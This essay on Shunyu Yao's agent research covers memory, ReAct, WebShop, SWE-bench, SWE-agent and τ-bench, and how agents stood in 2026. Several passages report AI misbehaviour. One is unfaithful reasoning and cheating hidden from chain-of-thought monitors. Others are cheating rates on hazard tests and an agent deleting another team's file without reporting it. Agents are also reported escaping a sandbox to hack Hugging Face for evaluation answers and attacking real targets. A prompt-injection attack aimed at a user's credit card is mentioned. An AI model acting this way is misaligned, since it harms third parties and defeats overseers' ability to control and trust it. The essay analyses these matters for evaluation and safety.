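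CoALA also defines "learning" unusually broadly. Adjusting a model's parameters, saving a Minecraft program and writing a note about a desk lamp all count, since each changes long-term memory. The risks differ, though, and CoALA warns that an agent that rewrites its own procedures can easily introduce bugs or undermine its designers' intentions.

The categories are not clear-cut. Shinn and colleagues call Reflexion's lessons episodic memory, while CoALA calls them semantic, although Yao co-wrote both papers. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes CoALA as the standard reference on agent memory but criticises it for not giving the two types different rules. The paper argues that a fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless it leads to a lasting habit. Reflexion applies the same rule to every lesson.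 In ALFWorld, it keeps the last three and drops older ones, even if they are still true.

### Where short-term memory ends

Yao also asked in the lecture whether a context of ten million tokens would count as long-term memory. By his own criteria, length alone isn't enough, because a longer context removes only one of the four limits on short-term memory. The agent still can't revise what is there, the model may still miss the relevant line, and the text still disappears when the task ends.

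Persistence depends on the surrounding program, because an LLM retains nothing from one call to the next. If the program supplied the same ten million tokens at the start of every task, they would serve as long-term memory, though a clumsy one with outdated entries beside their corrections. Long-term memory can also be small, as in Reflexion, which keeps only one to three short lessons. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a survey that compares the context to a computer's main memory and databases to its disk. By that analogy, enlarging the context doesn't make it persistent, just as a larger main memory still loses its contents when the power is off.

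The line between memory and environment is also movable, and the designer chooses where to draw it. For a ReAct agent, Wikipedia is an environment that it acts on by searching. CoALA allows Wikipedia to count as semantic memory when a system retrieves passages from it.

### Readable thoughts and safety

A ReAct agent's thoughts are in plain language, unlike an RL agent's policy. Yao argued in *Research Statement* that people can therefore diagnose an agent by reading its thoughts and correct it by editing them. In the 2022 paper's example, an agent that had failed an ALFWorld game completed the task after a person deleted one false sentence from a thought and added hints to another. This is good evidence that the thoughts influenced the actions in that game, but it is a single example, and Yao and colleagues left systematic study for later.

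The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini based a wider safety argument on the same feature in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. People can state its goal in words instead of designing a numerical reward that the agent might satisfy in an unintended way, and they can read its plans to see what it is about to do. The argument depends on these sentences determining what the agent does. If the underlying model also responds to something it doesn't write down, a reader will miss it.

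Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A thought can therefore affect an action, as it did in the edited game, and still omit a decisive influence on that action.

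This weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument more than it weakens Yao's claim about diagnosis. A ReAct agent's record also contains its actions and the environment's responses, so a reader can check a thought about a film's date against the retrieved article. The reader has no similar way to check a thought about the agent's reasons using the record.

Written reasoning can still expose misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a monitor caught a model cheating on programming tasks far more often when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when they also penalised the model in training for thoughts about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Written reasoning is therefore most useful for monitoring when developers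 don't train the model to make its reasoning look good.

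## The problems Yao called open, and their state in 2026

### Digital automation and its benchmarks

Late in the lecture, Yao argued that agents should take over routine work on computers. The examples in sha-huang's *LLM Agents* are filing expense reports, running experiments in a code editor and exploring research papers. Automating this work would have great practical value, but agents had made little progress on it. In his interview that month, Yao said the field lacked good tasks more than good methods. He wanted benchmarks that a program can grade, that resemble work people need done, and that researchers can extend to thousands of cases. Text games don't meet the last condition, because experts need about a year to write one.

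WebShop was his first attempt. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping requests. A program scores each purchase:

r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is low enough) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The factor r_type lowers the score for the wrong kind of product, such as butter in place of plant-based meat. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles that are good in the rain, for less than $90. It has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. Waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with hard soles for $80 would score 3/4, and only a score of 1 counts as success. The "experts" who set the human benchmark of 59.6% were the seven best of 13 trained crowd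 workers, so the benchmark is not an upper limit on what people can do. Agents trained in WebShop did about as well on the real Amazon and eBay sites, but Yao later criticised WebShop's requests as synthetic.

He thought SWE-bench struck a better balance, because its tasks come from programmers' real work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 code changes to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, keeping 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with suitable tests. The model receives the report and the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). At least one test that used to fail must now pass, and the tests of existing features must still pass. The programmers' own fixes changed about 33 lines on average. Claude 2, the best model in the original tests, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Even when it received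 exactly the files that the programmers had edited, it solved only 4.8%, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. Yao conceded that the filtering had been imperfect. OpenAI later helped improve it.

Agents have since improved greatly at both kinds of work. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports a success rate of 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Such an agent could probably complete Yao's expense report, though at that score somebody should still check the result.

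### Training models to act

LLMs learn from what people publish, which is mostly results. Someone who fixes a program, for example, rarely writes down every search and dead end. Yao therefore argued that developers should not only prompt models but also train them on records of agents at work. While working on ReAct, he told his manager at Google that they should hire as many people as possible to search the web and write down exactly what they were thinking.

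In *FireAct* (2023), Chen, Shu and colleagues, including Yao, used GPT-4 in place of those people. GPT-4 answered HotpotQA questions in the ReAct format, using Google search. The researchers kept 500 successful records and fine-tuned smaller models on them, adjusting the models' parameters to make similar behaviour more likely. The table gives the percentage of new HotpotQA questions each model answered correctly.

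| Model | Prompted with ReAct examples | Fine-tuned on GPT-4's records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 26.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4 | 42.0 | not tested |

Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 no longer needed examples in its prompt, which cut its time per question from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds. It also handled a faulty tool better. When the search engine returned nothing half the time, its score fell to 33.6%, and prompted GPT-3.5's fell to 20.8%.

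But training on HotpotQA hardly helped with yes/no or multiple-choice questions. The method also needs enough data. In a similar experiment with 162 records, *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) found that the fine-tuned agent scored 27.8% on HotpotQA, while prompted ReAct scored about 32%. And a model that imitates GPT-4's records will struggle to surpass GPT-4.

RL avoids that last problem, because the agent learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies it to agents that use tools while talking to a user. Other developers train agents to operate software from screenshots. One such agent is UI-TARS, which *CUA-SWE* (2026) includes in its survey. Training for agents is now normal practice, largely as Yao recommended. It brought a new difficulty, because RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, including cheating. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та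 Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

### Interfaces for agents

Yao also argued that software should suit the agents that use it. Designers have spent decades testing screens and menus on people, and he wanted similar experiments on agents. In the interview, he guessed that good, reliable tools made up about 90% of an agent.

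In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and varied its agent-computer interface, the commands and displays through which it operates software. They started with the Linux shell, a text window in which programmers type commands. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file, and it doesn't report whether an edit was valid. SWE-agent displays 100 lines of a file at a time, lets the model replace a range of lines with one command, and then displays the result. It rejects edits that introduce certain errors, such as invalid syntax, and shows the model the error.

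With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench, while the best earlier system, which couldn't interact with the code, had solved 3.8%. Yang and colleagues then changed one feature of SWE-agent at a time and tested each change on 300 of the tasks.

| Interface | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| No worked demonstration in the prompt | 16.3 |
| No special search commands | 15.7 |
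| All earlier outputs kept in the context | 15.0 |
| Whole file displayed | 12.7 |
| Search results displayed one by one | 12.0 |
| Plain shell | 11.0 |
| No special edit command | 10.3 |
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 7.3 |

The paper's headline gain over the shell, 10.7 percentage points, is overstated because only SWE-agent had a demonstration in that comparison. The gain is 7 points if both agents have a demonstration and 9 if neither does. The three smallest effects in the table are differences of five to nine tasks each, which is too few to support firm conclusions.

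The model did worse with search results displayed one by one, as in editors for human programmers, than with no search commands at all. It tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context. Yao's explanation was that people have a small working memory and need information in small pieces, whereas a model can take in a hundred results at once and pick the relevant ones. The SWE-agent paper supports this only in part, because the model did much worse when shown the whole file than when shown 100 lines, and when a search finds more than 50 matches, the tool shows none of them and returns a message telling the model to narrow the search.

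One reason for using text commands has since disappeared. Yang and colleagues wrote that models couldn't yet see well enough to operate graphical programs directly, but agents now do this routinely. In *CUA-SWE*, an agent writes code and operates graphical software within the same task. This kind of training adapts the model to interfaces made for people, whereas SWE-agent adapted the interface to the model. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats SWE-agent as transitional and proposes going further, by redesigning software so that machines can call it directly. Screen-reading agents seem the better choice for old programs that nobody will rewrite. Yao hoped that a single interface could often serve both people and agents, and gave the example of function calling, in which a model fills in the arguments of a named command.

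### Simulated customers and repeated attempts

Yao said that existing benchmarks mostly measured whether an agent could solve a task at least once in many attempts. That is enough for a programmer, who can run an agent a hundred times and keep the one solution that passes the tests. He said that customer service depends instead on doing simple things reliably for people who don't supply all the details at the start. A customer who wants to change a flight, for example, needs the agent to get it right the first time.

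*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents, with GPT-4 playing the customers. The agent can look up and change database records, and it must follow a written policy. The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if the final database shows the bottle's return and no other change, and if its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

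To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The usual measure in programming, pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. If c of n trials of a task succeed, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark averages these over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four trials. The four trials form six pairs. In three of them both trials succeed, so pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

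For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9^8), while its pass@8 is almost 100%.

The 43% holds only if all tasks are equally hard for the agent. An agent that always solved nine tasks out of ten and never solved the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90% too. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models in the paper, was somewhere in between. It solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, which would imply a pass^8 of 2% if they were all equally hard. The measured figure was a little under 25%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time.

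GPT-4o solved 35.2% of the airline tasks, where the rules are more complicated. Removing the policy from its prompt lowered its score by 22.4 points there but only 4.4 in the shop, which suggests it had handled the shop mostly by common sense. In just over half of the 36 failures the researchers analysed, the agent entered wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. They didn't test Reflexion, which learns from failed attempts, because an agent has only one chance to serve a real customer.

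Later benchmarks make the customer more active or the work more varied. In τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* uses for evaluation, the customer also has tools. For example, a support agent and a caller might fix a technical fault together. *T1-Bench* (2026) simulates customers across several kinds of service, where bookings, changes and cancellations can depend on one another.

### Real work and cheating

Two evaluations from late 2026 give a broader view of reliability, though neither reports pass^k. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and graded the quality of the finished work by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong,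 Burnham and Bye, 2026) had given the leaders at that time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average score of 65% on such tasks.

Gray Swan, a security company, runs each model through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and reports the average share of runs in which the model cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Over eight runs, each in a randomly chosen scenario, a rate of 4.1% gives a 28% chance of at least one cheat, and a rate of 0.8% gives 6%.

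Reliability, the problem Yao stressed most for practical use, remains open. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test but fell short of Epoch's standard. An agent that rarely cheats can still do inadequate work, so someone choosing one for unsupervised use would need both results.

### Yao's later view of evaluation

In his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Yao argued that evaluation would now matter more than training. Large models combined with reasoning and RL could solve one benchmark after another, yet the economy had changed little. He questioned the habits of leaving people out of test tasks and scoring every task separately, even though employees get better at a job by doing it. τ-bench avoids the first habit but depends on the second, because pass^k requires the agent to start each attempt with no memory of the last.

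In June 2026, Yao, by then chief AI scientist at Tencent, said that methods had matured and that good problems were harder to find. He had made much the same complaint in the 2024 interview, noting that papers about methods get far more citations than papers about tasks.

Epoch's results support Yao on the need for better evaluation but count against one of his criteria. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate what AI can do at work, and one is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Yao asked for such tasks in 2024. Easy grading made SWE-bench practical to run at scale, but requiring it excludes work whose quality only an experienced person can judge.

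### Deleted files and attacked servers

A year before the lecture, Yao and Narasimhan (2023) discussed four kinds of risk from agents in *Language Agents in the Digital World*: mistakes, malicious use, lost jobs and threats to human existence. An agent that deletes files or carries out transactions could do great harm before anyone noticed an error. Criminals could use agents to attack websites or run phishing schemes. They could also plant malicious code in a web page to make a harmless agent reveal its user's credit card number. In his research statement, Yao gave two examples of potential harm: deleting files and attacking servers.

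Neither example appears in sha-huang's or gozhiyuan's notes on the lecture. sha-huang's notes mention reliability in high-consequence roles such as customer service. gozhiyuan's *LLM Agents* adds safety, unintended consequences and human oversight, but in such general terms that these points may be gozhiyuan's own. Yao may have said more than either note-taker wrote down.

A reliable agent isn't necessarily safe. In τ-bench, an agent can break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, yet still get full marks, and possibly a perfect pass^8 score.

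Agents have since done both things Yao named. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes the same evaluation as evidence of a growing problem of control.

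Yao and Narasimhan had listed attacks on websites under malicious use, for which they proposed regulation and criminal penalties. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, so criminal penalties would not have stopped them. The limits on agents' actions and the human supervision that Yao and Narasimhan proposed against mistakes are more relevant here. They had also described sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed environment, as a basic precaution already in use, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox.
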